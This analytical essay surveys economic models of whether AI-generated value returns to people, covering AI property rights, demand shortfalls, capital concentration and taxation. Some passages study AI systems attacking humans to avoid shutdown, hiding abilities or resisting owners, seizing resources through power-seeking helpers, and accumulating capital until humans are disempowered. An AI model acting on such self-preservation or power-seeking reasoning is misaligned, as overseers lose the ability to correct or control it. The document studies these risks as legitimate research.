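People in Thompson's games can punish, flee or stop working, but they never attack an AI that has done nothing yet. Salib and Goldstein (2026) add this possibility in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. An AI that was willing to buy zinc might then attack because it expected people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides could gain from many small trades and would have more to lose from a fight.

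Small trades help only if each side believes the other will keep its word. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks such bargains would be especially difficult between humans and AI. People can't easily measure an AI's capabilities or understand its reasoning, so they may misjudge what it would accept. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that AIs currently have no way to deal with humans who break an agreement. In Thompson's first game, only people can punish the other side. That imbalance does no harm in a single sale, but it matters if the AI is deciding whether to pay for next year's zinc.

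### Helpers that an AI cannot control

An AI might also buy what it wants because becoming strong enough to steal it seems too risky. Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. His paperclip-making AI begins with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. If every increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining power until it can take everything.

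Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a helper that specialises in gaining power. Such a helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take everything for its own goal, leaving the paperclip AI unable to make any paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the helper on. It would still create research helpers, since they could not seize its resources, and would get its wire through voluntary trade.

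Gans considers whether the AI could program the helper to hand over what it seized and then stop. He doubts it, because a helper that could never be certain it had finished would have a reason to keep running and gather more power. He admits his argument fails if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate system, and he leaves open whether it can. Thompson assumes his superintelligence is strong enough to control any helpers.

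The argument also treats the loss of control as certain. Suppose the AI could make a million paperclips by trading and a trillion if an obedient helper seized all the world's metal. If it cared only about the expected number of paperclips, it would switch the helper on if it thought the chance of obedience was better than one in a million. The control problem would restrain such an AI only if solving it were practically hopeless even for a superintelligence.

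Gans adds that if AIs can obtain resources only through voluntary trade, their existence can't make humans worse off. This holds for the people who do the trading, but a tenant farmer can still be worse off if his landlord chooses to rent the land he farms to a paperclip factory.

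## Models in which demand falls because income is not spent

Even if AI systems never owned or stole anything, what they produce might fail to reach most people. When a company replaces its staff with AI, the dismissed workers lose their wages and buy less. If the company's owners don't spend the money saved on wages, other firms lose customers, and machines stand idle even though they could make plenty of goods.

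### A memo from 2028

The best-known version of this argument is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028 that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it (Brady, 2026). In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Citrini (2026) calls the memo a scenario, not a prediction.

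The central idea is "ghost GDP" (gross domestic product), meaning output that "shows up in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy". A cluster of computer chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, but it doesn't buy restaurant meals or holidays as they did. The dismissed workers spend less, so firms that sell to them lose revenue, buy more AI to protect their profits and dismiss more staff. One product manager who earned $180,000 becomes an Uber driver earning $45,000, and many people like her do the same, which pushes down other drivers' pay.

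Citrini's figures show where the money goes more clearly than the phrase "ghost GDP" does. A company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, who spend much of it on chips, electricity and buildings, which gives other people an income. The company keeps the other $15 million, and Citrini writes that record profits went straight back into computing power. If so, nearly all the money is still spent, but it has moved from restaurants to chip factories. This badly hurts restaurant workers but does not reduce total demand. The memo is also inconsistent about output. In its scenario, the US economy shrinks for two quarters in a row by mid-2027, yet Citrini later writes that "the output is still there".

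Investors took the memo seriously, perhaps partly because van Geelen claimed that his portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023 (Fortune, 2026). IBM's shares fell by about 13% on Monday 23 February, and Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) credits the memo with helping to start the sell-off. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* attributes an 821-point move in the Dow Jones share index and a 9% fall at the investment firm KKR to the memo. Both sources are newsletters, and new US tariffs were also taking effect that week. The economist Paul Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The fall in share prices is evidence that investors were nervous, but it is little evidence of whether the scenario could happen.

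### What the economists answered

Brian Albrecht replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that ghost GDP cannot exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. Whoever owns the chips in North Dakota has therefore earned the money.

An owner can earn a dollar without spending it. Suppose a carmaker builds 100 cars and sells 80. Statisticians count the other 20 as the firm's investment in inventory, so output and spending still match on paper. But the carmaker builds fewer cars the next year, so unsold output can't keep adding to the national accounts for long. The danger would be that machines produce less than they could.

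In *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, Cingari (2026) quotes Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, on Say's law, the principle that production generates income. MacDonell added that whoever receives the income is likely to spend it, and that if they did not, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still had room to cut interest rates.

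Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities gave the fullest reply, which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises. He argues that AI lowers costs, so prices fall and people's money buys more. Firms reinvest their higher profits, distribute them, pay them in tax or spend them. According to Citadel, Citrini's outcome requires wages to collapse and owners to spend none of their income. This answers the claim, but the second condition is too strong, because owners who spend a fifth of their income can still cause a slump if nobody invests the rest.

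Many of the other replies doubt only that a collapse is under way or could come quickly. Flight pointed out that job adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and argued that new technologies spread slowly at first and that a rush to automate would make computing power more expensive than some workers. Peter Williams of 22V Research found no sign of a collapse in hiring plans. The strategist Ed Yardeni wrote that AI was making workers more productive without eliminating them. In February 2026 these were good reasons not to expect mass unemployment within months. But they concern an economy in which AI did a small part of the work, so they provide very little evidence about one in which it does nearly all of it.

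Workers can miss out even if demand does not collapse. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels. In an Engels' pause, profits return to people and the economy grows, but most of the gain goes to factory owners. The tech analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested the period as a parallel to AI. According to Lichtenberg, Allen believes that the US and British economies have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

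### An island with too many coconuts

The economist Alex Imas models the worry about demand in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He begins with a parable he credits to Tom Cunningham. On an island, 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend all their wages. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

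Someone then invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish become much cheaper, and the workers may be better off than before. Next someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other work to move to, so they earn and spend nothing. The owners still want only the 200 items a day they ate between them before, although the machines could supply 10,000.

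In Imas's model, the important difference between workers and owners is their marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that they spend on consumption. Workers spend 90 cents and owners 20. People also buy some things whatever their income, which he calls baseline consumption. In the simplest version nobody invests, so firms make only what consumers buy:

*output = baseline consumption + average propensity to consume × output*

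Solving for output gives

*output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)*

The average depends on who receives the income. Imas compares an economy in which workers receive 60% of it with one in which AI has cut their share to 5%:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' spending per dollar of output | 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Owners' spending per dollar of output | 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 |
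| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Part of each dollar left unspent | 0.38 | 0.765 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 / 0.38 = 100 | 40 / 0.765 ≈ 52 |

Before AI, baseline spending of 38 becomes income, and people spend 62% of it, or about 23.6. That becomes income in turn, and the rounds add up to 100. After AI, baseline spending is 40, but people spend less than a quarter of their income, so the next two rounds are 9.4 and 2.2, and the total is about 52. Output has fallen by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

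The workers' income falls from 60 to 2.6, while the owners' income rises from 40 to about 50. Since the owners gain even in a severe slump, self-interest can't be relied on to make them prevent one.

The model doesn't specify whose money pays for the baseline. The 40 equals the income people leave unspent, and nearly all of that belongs to the owners. If the baseline is largely workers' food and rent, the owners must be lending or giving them the money. Workers who borrowed it would soon face mounting interest, as people did when they borrowed from the AI sector.

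### How much people can want

Satiation, the point at which people have enough of a good, is one reason owners in this example spend so little of each extra dollar. It also explains why baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40 even though prices fall by 30%. To keep output at 100, either the baseline would have to double to 76.5 or owners would have to spend about 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20.

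Imas illustrates satiation with artificial light, an example from the economist Luis Garicano. The real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not use 40,000 times as much. A reader of the essay replied, without giving a source, that each person now uses about 13,000 times as much. If that is right, spending on light per person fell by about two thirds, but people were far from satiated for most of the period.

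Flight's reply to Citrini cites John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Productivity rose as Keynes expected, but people chose new goods and services over shorter hours. Imas accepts that full satiation of wants is a big assumption, and mentions air conditioning and video games as things earlier generations never thought to want.

History is a weaker guide to how much the owners would spend, because the people who found new things to want over the past century were mostly spending wages. If a few thousand people received nearly all of a much larger income, they would have to want far more expensive things to spend it all. They might well, since space travel or a few extra decades of life could use up almost any sum. But if machines supplied those things, the spending would keep output high without giving anyone else an income.

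The simple model is also far too sensitive to the labour share. With a baseline of 40, output falls below 100 once the labour share drops below about 57%, three points below its starting value. According to Citrini's memo, the US labour share fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, yet the economy grew substantially over that period. Something must have made up for the lost consumption, and the obvious candidates are new products, borrowing and investment.

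### When savings are invested

Owners can invest the income they don't consume. Investment is also spending, as in Korinek's robot economy, so output then equals consumption plus investment.

Imas gives figures for this version too. Before AI, investment makes up 15 of an output of 100, which implies a baseline of 23, since 23 + 62 + 15 = 100. Once the labour share has collapsed, people would consume only 23 + 23.5 = 46.5 at the same level of output. Investment would have to rise from 15 to 53.5 to fill the gap. If firms continued to invest 15% of output instead, output would fall to

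23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

This is lower than the 52 in the version without investment. Firms that sell less need fewer factories, so they cut their orders, which reduces sales further.

Interest rates ordinarily limit such a spiral. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, rates fall, which encourages borrowing until the two balance. The natural rate is the rate that would balance them at full output. But lenders can keep cash, which pays no interest, so they won't accept a rate much below zero. If the natural rate were −4%, the actual rate would stop near zero and firms would invest too little. In this situation, called a liquidity trap, output would fall until people were too poor to save more than firms would invest.

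MacDonell judged that the US economy was far from such a trap. Interest rates also stay well above the floor in at least the early part of Citrini's scenario, where the yield on ten-year government bonds falls only from 4.3% to 3.2%.

Superintelligence could also push the natural rate up. Imas considers investment of more than half of output unrealistic "unless there are many more profitable investment options", and a technology that could do almost any job might provide those options. China has invested over 40% of its output for many years, so a share above 50% would be extreme but not unthinkable. An economy that grew as fast as Hanson's would offer plenty to invest in. A liquidity trap seems more likely after such a boom, when the owners have built everything profitable and still don't want to consume.

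### Why Imas expects growth to continue

Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, although weak demand could slow its growth. He expects people to keep some jobs during a gradual transition, for instance where buyers want a person they can trust or the law requires human judgement. He also expects owners to discover new things to buy, and investors to pay for developing them. He thinks governments would respond before output fell, perhaps with more social insurance or a public fund that pays dividends.

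Not all of these reasons would still hold once superintelligence arrives. A gradual transition makes a sudden slump less likely, but it is little reason for optimism about an economy in which wages have already fallen to 5% of income. Political pressure may also weaken if a state no longer needs its people's work. The arguments about new wants and new investment hold up better because they depend on owners rather than workers. But they are reasons to expect high output, and Imas warns that output is a poor guide to how people fare. If output in his example economy had stayed at 100, workers would still have received only 5 instead of 60.

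### An economy that saves too little

Technology can also shrink an economy because people save too little. Imas describes a model of this, *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which an economy makes two things. Machines and software produce "corn", which stands for all goods that can be automated. People produce "prayers", which stand for personal services such as therapy. Everyone works and saves when young and lives on their savings when old, and those savings pay for all the economy's machines.

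Software gets better in this model by lasting longer. If 70% of it survives from one generation to the next, rather than none, the stock of software eventually grows to more than three times what each generation writes. At first this makes coders more valuable, because their code keeps earning money after they finish it. They earn and save more, and their savings pay for more machines. But the old software competes with new coders. For example, nobody needs to hire a programmer to improve a chess program that already beats every human. Coders then switch to the model's other job, offering prayers, and wages fall in both jobs. Young people on lower wages save less, so the next generation has fewer machines to work with, and wages fall again.

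In one simulation, the young save a fifth of their wages and the share of software that survives rises from zero to 70%. National income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. Wages end up 25% lower and the stock of machines 65% lower, although there is more software than ever. If the young instead save 85% of their wages, people are permanently better off.

This is the opposite of Imas's slump, in which the owners save more than anyone will invest, so the remedies differ. To prevent Imas's slump, a government should give money to people who will spend it, but in Benzell's economy the money should go to people who will save it. Imas suggests that widespread ownership of capital could help with both problems.

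The simulated losses also take a long time to appear, because each period lasts 30 to 40 years. Governments and pension funds would have decades to build up the missing savings. The model assumes that old people consume everything they own, but many rich people leave large fortunes to their heirs. If a small group of wealthy families received most of the income from AI, too much saving seems a more likely problem than too little. The value in *Robots Are Us* goes to the generation alive during the boom, at the expense of its grandchildren, rather than to the machines.

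### Firms that dismiss each other's customers

Citrini's memo also argues that firms might automate too much: "Each company's individual response was rational. The collective result was catastrophic." The memo does not model this, but an invented example shows how it could happen.

Suppose twenty firms sell equal amounts to the same workers, and each can replace a worker who earns $50,000 with an AI service that costs $30,000. Workers spend 90% of their pay and owners spend 20% of their income, as in Imas's model. When a firm replaces one worker, $20,000 of the worker's pay goes to the firm's owners and $30,000 goes to the AI supplier's owners. Consumer spending from that $50,000 drops from $45,000 to $10,000, so the twenty firms together lose $35,000 in sales, or $1,750 each. If 80 cents of each dollar of lost sales would have been profit, each firm loses $1,400 in profit.

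A firm that replaces one worker saves $20,000 and loses $1,400, so it gains $18,600. But if all twenty firms do the same, each saves $20,000 and loses 20 × $1,400 = $28,000, which leaves it $8,000 worse off. A firm that kept its worker while the other nineteen automated would do even worse, losing $26,600. A single firm that made all the sales would keep the worker, because it would bear the whole $28,000.

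The twenty firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, but shareholders who also own the AI supplier could still come out ahead, like the owners in Imas's example, because the supplier takes in $30,000 for each worker replaced. Firms that sell to ordinary workers and own no part of the AI business are most at risk. The result also depends on how much profit a firm makes on its last few sales. If that were 40 cents per dollar instead of 80, each firm would lose $14,000 and save $20,000, so automating would pay even if every firm did it.

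### Idle machines and busy machines

When demand falls short, people go without goods because nobody with money wants what the machines could make, so the machines stand idle. A one-way flow also leaves people without goods, even though the machines are always busy, because AI systems use all the output themselves. People would get nothing from Korinek's robot factories, for example, even though the factories would completely eliminate a shortfall of demand.

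The difference appears when a government gives people money. On the island, the machines can make 10,000 items a day and the owners eat 200. Feeding all 100 workers would take another 2,000, which the machines could make at almost no extra cost. If the machines had cut down the groves to make room for servers, the same money would only push up the price of the remaining coconuts.

In Imas's first model, a transfer of about 52 a year from owners to workers would bring output back to 100. Workers would then have 57 and spend about 51, owners would keep 43 and spend about 9, and the baseline would supply the other 40. Owners would be only about 7 worse off than in the slump, when they had about 50, because the recovery would nearly double their income before tax.

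The transfer would have to continue every year, since the workers would still earn only 5, and it would have to come mostly from taxes on something other than work. Because the US government relies heavily on taxing wages, federal revenue in Citrini's scenario falls 12% below forecast just as more people need support. A government that couldn't agree on a new tax might let a shortfall continue for decades, even if humans owned every machine.

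Some of the damage would outlast the shortfall in demand. A family without wages might sell its house or fields to get through the slump, most likely to one of the owners with money to spare. The family would not get that property back when demand recovered and the machines started up again.

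## Who owns the returns: law, shareholding and tax

The simplest objection to a one-way flow is that a machine's earnings belong to its owner. As long as humans own AI systems, the first of the five conditions fails and the systems' income returns to people, though possibly to only a few.

Suppose a US company makes a dollar of profit from AI before interest and tax, though many AI developers do not yet make a profit. It pays 10 cents to its lenders as interest. The federal government takes 21% of the remaining 90 cents, or about 19 cents, which leaves 71 cents for the shareholders. A pension fund with a tenth of the shares has a claim to 7 cents on behalf of its members. A foreign investor with the same stake has the same claim, but that money leaves the country. If the company spends the 71 cents on chips instead of paying a dividend, the shareholders own part of a bigger company, but they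 get no cash until they sell their shares or the company pays one.

Many people get none of the shareholders' 71 cents. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022, and about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned. Private companies, whose shares ordinary savers usually can't buy, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A saver can still own a little of a private AI company indirectly, for instance through shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

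### What an AI system can own today

*AI Rights for Human Safety* points out that US law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, and property can't own anything. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents lack the registered legal identity that gives people and firms access to the courts.

Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law clarifying that a "person" in the state code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted such measures, and reports that Oklahoma's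 House passed one by 94 votes to 2. It objects that these laws permanently close the question of AI personhood, though a later legislature could presumably repeal them.

A definition like Tennessee's would prevent an AI system from holding land in its own name. But companies are legal persons too, and the definition does not specify who may run one. An Ohio bill would go further and prohibit AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, as Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. The bill had two committee hearings in late 2025 and was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. Fox News reports that Missouri legislators have introduced a similar ban on AI systems holding corporate roles or owning property.

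The sponsors of Tennessee's law mentioned AI-powered robots that companies had appointed as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026)). Being chief executive gives a robot no claim on the profits, and the people who appointed it can presumably dismiss it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that the White House intervened against a Missouri senator's bill to deny AI personhood. That bill would also have banned harmful deepfake videos, and the White House had recently opposed AI bills in Florida and Utah. It therefore seems to object to state regulation of AI, and its intervention is little evidence that it wants AI systems to own property.

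The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that US company law already allows something close to AI ownership. Delaware, where many large companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be human, but a limited liability company needs no board. In Bayern's scheme, a person founds a limited liability company as its only member, signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns. The company still owns its bank account, and only the program directs the company. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a while, so Bayern has also suggested using two companies that own each other.

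Judges might well refuse to accept this, since the legislators who wrote the rules were hardly thinking of companies without people. Even if it worked, it would stop only dividends from returning value to people. The company would still owe tax, customers could sue it, and creditors could seize its assets. Ohio's bill would outlaw the arrangement, but a company might comply without changing much by appointing a human manager who signed whatever the program proposed.

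### The case for letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems the rights that Ohio's bill would forbid, as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma they see between humans and AIs. They show that a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, though a more obvious protection, may not be enough.

In the model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and its opponent gets nothing.

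Protecting the AI amounts to giving it part of the humans' 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000, or it will fight back. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack them. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions. But if attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because giving up even 1,000 leaves humans with 2,999, below 3,000. The AI also has reason to doubt that the protection will last, since everything the AI gains from it is a loss to the humans who grant it.

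Trade instead creates gains that both sides can share. In a second example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if they complete a sale and 1 if they don't. If one of them cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without a court, neither dares to trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both keep their word. Salib and Goldstein imagine people supplying computing power to an AI in exchange for a cure for cancer. At present such a contract is unenforceable at best.

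These rights would change how value returns to people. In the accounting example, the AI sector's surplus of 40 was profit for its human owners. If the sector owned itself, people would get some of the 40 back only if it bought more from them, owed them money or paid tax. The proposal would deliberately meet the first condition for a one-way flow and rely on the other conditions not being met. Investors would probably not build such a system unless it owed them something, as in Hanson's model, where machines repay the cost of their construction.

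The exchange could still be worthwhile for people if the AI would otherwise hide its abilities or resist its owners. Forty in dividends is worth little if the system that should earn it is fighting to survive. But if its owners could control it without a fight, people would be giving up the dividends for very little.

Much would depend on what the AI could buy. A system allowed to own money and computers but not farmland or power stations could trade with people without taking what they need to live. This restriction would fit the "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz suggested, whereas Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary property rights. Hadfield and Koh describe another reason to give AI agents assets, that courts would have something to seize when an agent caused harm. A deposit of a fixed size could meet that need without giving the agent a right to unlimited wealth.

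Contracts also need a court that both sides obey. Salib and Goldstein concede that no court could enforce a promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue. A superintelligence strong enough to ignore a judgment could break smaller contracts too. It would then honor them only to preserve future trade, so people would still need something to sell.

### Who would hold the capital

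Even if people own all the machines, the returns could go to very few of them. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because as the rich accumulated machines, workers to operate them became scarcer, so wages rose and returns on capital fell. Once robots can operate the machines, extra capital no longer needs workers, and this correction stops.

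Trammell and Patel measure current inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares, it appears to be well over 0.9. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation because it does not help to make chips, robots or energy. Land could eventually become much more valuable, but outside cities it is only a small part of the price of a typical house.

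If everyone then saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, inequality would stop growing, perhaps at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich save a larger share or earn a higher return, inequality keeps growing. Suppose a rich family earns 12% a year on its wealth and saves 90% of that, while a poorer family earns 8% and saves half. After 50 years, the poorer family's wealth has grown 7-fold and the rich family's about 169-fold, so the ratio between them is 24 times what it was.

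Those without capital would find it very hard to catch up. Young people today can earn wages and save, and poor countries have grown by giving their workers imported machines. Neither route works if labour earns almost nothing. A country with valuable minerals might do better, but Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. The accounting example would literally describe a country that owned no part of the AI sector, because the 40 would belong to foreigners whether or not any AI system owned itself.

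Some capital might end up without a human owner. US private foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel consider this requirement nearly meaningless if returns are many times higher, since a foundation that earned 30% and spent 5% would still grow by a quarter every year. If AI systems managed its money and its purpose did not involve people, it would become the automated charity that Scott Alexander expected to stay small.

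Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, labour's share reaches zero only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, investors would have to keep earning enough to cover wear, obsolescence and their own impatience, however many machines already existed. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, new machines must always produce at least 33% of their cost per year. Albrecht thinks returns are more likely to fall below this level at some point, with capital's share settling at perhaps 70% or 80%.

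If robots can build robots, it is easier than it looks for machines to earn the return savers require. In the robot economy described earlier, a robot produces output worth 60% of its cost each year and loses 50% to wear, which leaves 10%, well above the 3% that savers want. Obsolescence can also benefit investors, since it usually means that next year's savings buy better machines. Albrecht's objection is stronger where land or energy is scarce, because returns on machines then fall as their number grows. But the owners of land and energy then gain, which does not help workers who own neither.

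A labour share of 20% would also be far from equality. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. Albrecht, Trammell and Patel all assume that owners can keep what they own and enforce their rights to it.

### How owners could lose their share

In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humans who live on income from AI with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, which should have made them ideally placed to profit from factories and railways. But within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, often without violence.

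According to Millidge, they lost it partly because wealth took new forms. Factories earned far more than farmland and could expand much faster, and many of their founders started with little money and reinvested their profits. Someone who owned a share of every established business would have missed most of this growth. Investors today face the same difficulty, because an index fund can't hold start-ups that don't sell shares to the public.

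Landowners also could not charge newcomers the full value of what they used. If an owner knows that a field is worth 100 a year to any farmer, he can set the rent close to 100. If a manufacturer could earn 1,000 on the same field, the owner may not know this and may gladly accept 150. The manufacturer keeps 850 and builds another factory. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way, because people will not understand the agents' businesses well enough to charge them the right price for computing power or loans.

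Even small losses of ownership compound. If people lose 1% of their share of all capital to AI systems in each round of investment, they own half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 229. Millidge thinks established owners usually keep less than half of the value in each round, in which case they would own less than 1% after seven rounds.

People's share of capital can shrink while they grow richer. Suppose they start with all of it, total capital grows by 10% in each round, and they lose 1% of their share each time. After 69 rounds they own half of the total, but that half is worth about 360 times what they had at the start. Millidge accepts that people might live in great abundance while their share approached zero. A shrinking share matters more for buying things in fixed supply, such as farmland. People with half of all wealth can probably outbid machines for it, but people with a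 thousandth may not be able to, even if they own plenty of other goods.

The comparison with aristocrats overlooks that the industrialists who replaced them were also human, so the value moved from some people to others. Value can leak to machines only if the machines can keep it. Today, when an AI agent gets computing power at too low a price, the extra profit goes to its human owner. The calculation also assumes that nothing flows back. If AI systems lost half a percent of their share to people in each round, through rent or tax, the human share would settle at a third. Millidge concludes that people should prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs from emerging, and he thinks there is little economic incentive to build them.

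His last argument applies even if machines own nothing, because AI managers could collect the agency rents that Korinek describes. Shareholders' legal rights mainly protect them against the worst abuses. A shareholder who suspected the managers of diverting profits would have to prove it in court, perhaps using accounts kept by the same AI systems.

### States that no longer need their people

Shareholders depend on the state to enforce their rights, and people who own nothing depend on it to tax those who do. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how both could fail. Governments eager for growth and military strength could exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies could absorb energy, logistics and other industries into a parallel economy based mainly in the United States and China. The companies could then punish a country by cutting off its access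 to AI, which would disrupt it much as a national strike would. A small country that tried to tax a foreign AI company might therefore have to back down, whatever its courts decided.

Carvalho also argues that elites have always needed workers and soldiers, and that once AI and robots replace both, elites will have no incentive to pay for public education or a basic income and may try to reverse the reforms of the 20th century. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. His prediction of extreme concentration depends on AI staying expensive to develop and hard to copy. If many firms could build equally good systems cheaply, no single company could threaten a country.

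*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and five co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a hostile elite. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. As AI takes over more of the work in each, this dependence weakens. Changes in one area also make the others harder to correct, for instance when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape the law. People could lose their influence gradually, even if no AI system broke a law or seized anything.

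A government that gets most of its tax revenue from a few AI companies is in much the same position as a rentier state funded by oil. Elections could still force it to share the money, but it would suffer little financially if it didn't.

Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. When people no longer earn their income by working, a government can tax heavily without discouraging work, and voters may consider inherited fortunes less deserved than salaries. They also argue that people can have power because they are able to cause destruction, as well as because they are needed. Carvalho's own history gives this some support, since he says rich countries built their welfare states to stave off revolution. But Trammell and Patel admit that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress, just when people would need the threat of one.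 Their point that democracy has to last is probably more useful, because it implies that people should secure their share while governments still depend on them.

### Taxes on capital, land and computing power

Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive global tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They recommend taxing inheritances more heavily because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so these taxes discourage saving less.

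The tax would have to apply worldwide because capital can move, and it could move much faster in an automated economy. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, it will have twice as much within a year. Robot factories would also not need to be near skilled workers, and some might operate in international waters or in space, where no country could easily tax them. A tax haven might grow so fast that it became too powerful for other countries to punish.

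Albrecht objects that a capital tax can hurt workers, even if every country adopts it. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax, and governments take half of all income from capital. A machine must then earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the ones that would have earned 6%. The people who would have worked with those machines produce less, and their wages fall. The argument applies to the long run, because a new tax doesn't remove machines that already exist. It also matters little when labour earns almost nothing, because wages then have little room to fall. A heavy tax on capital therefore suits Trammell and Patel's fully automated economy better than the decades leading up to it.

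Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption and on land as alternatives. A consumption tax does not penalise saving, but it collects little from a rich family that reinvests nearly everything. It collects nothing from an AI system that spends its income only on more machines, unless the law counts that spending as consumption.

Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Trammell and Patel consider a tax on natural resources insufficient because it can't raise more than the roughly 5% of income that resources earn. This is a good objection if the aim is to limit inequality. But if the world economy grew twentyfold, 5% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. A tax on land and resources could then give everyone a comfortable income, even though the owners of machines would still be vastly richer.

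Governments could also tax computing power, for example by charging data centres for every hour that a chip runs. Such a tax would work even on an AI system that owned itself and declared no profits, since a large data centre is difficult to hide. Its main weakness is that a charge of, say, 20 cents an hour would be the same whether the chip was designing a vaccine or writing advertisements. If better software let one chip do the work of ten, the revenue from the same work would fall by 90%. Data centres, like other capital, can also move to countries with lower taxes.

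### Public shares and dividends

A government can own part of the AI sector instead of taxing it. If an AI company with 100 shares issued 25 new ones to a public fund, the fund would own a fifth of the company and receive a fifth of any dividends. It would also gain from profits that the company reinvested, which a tax on dividends would miss. A country without AI companies could buy shares in foreign ones if it had the money and the companies were willing to sell. The fund would get nothing from an AI system that owned itself. A government that depended on the dividends might also hesitate to regulate the companies paying them.

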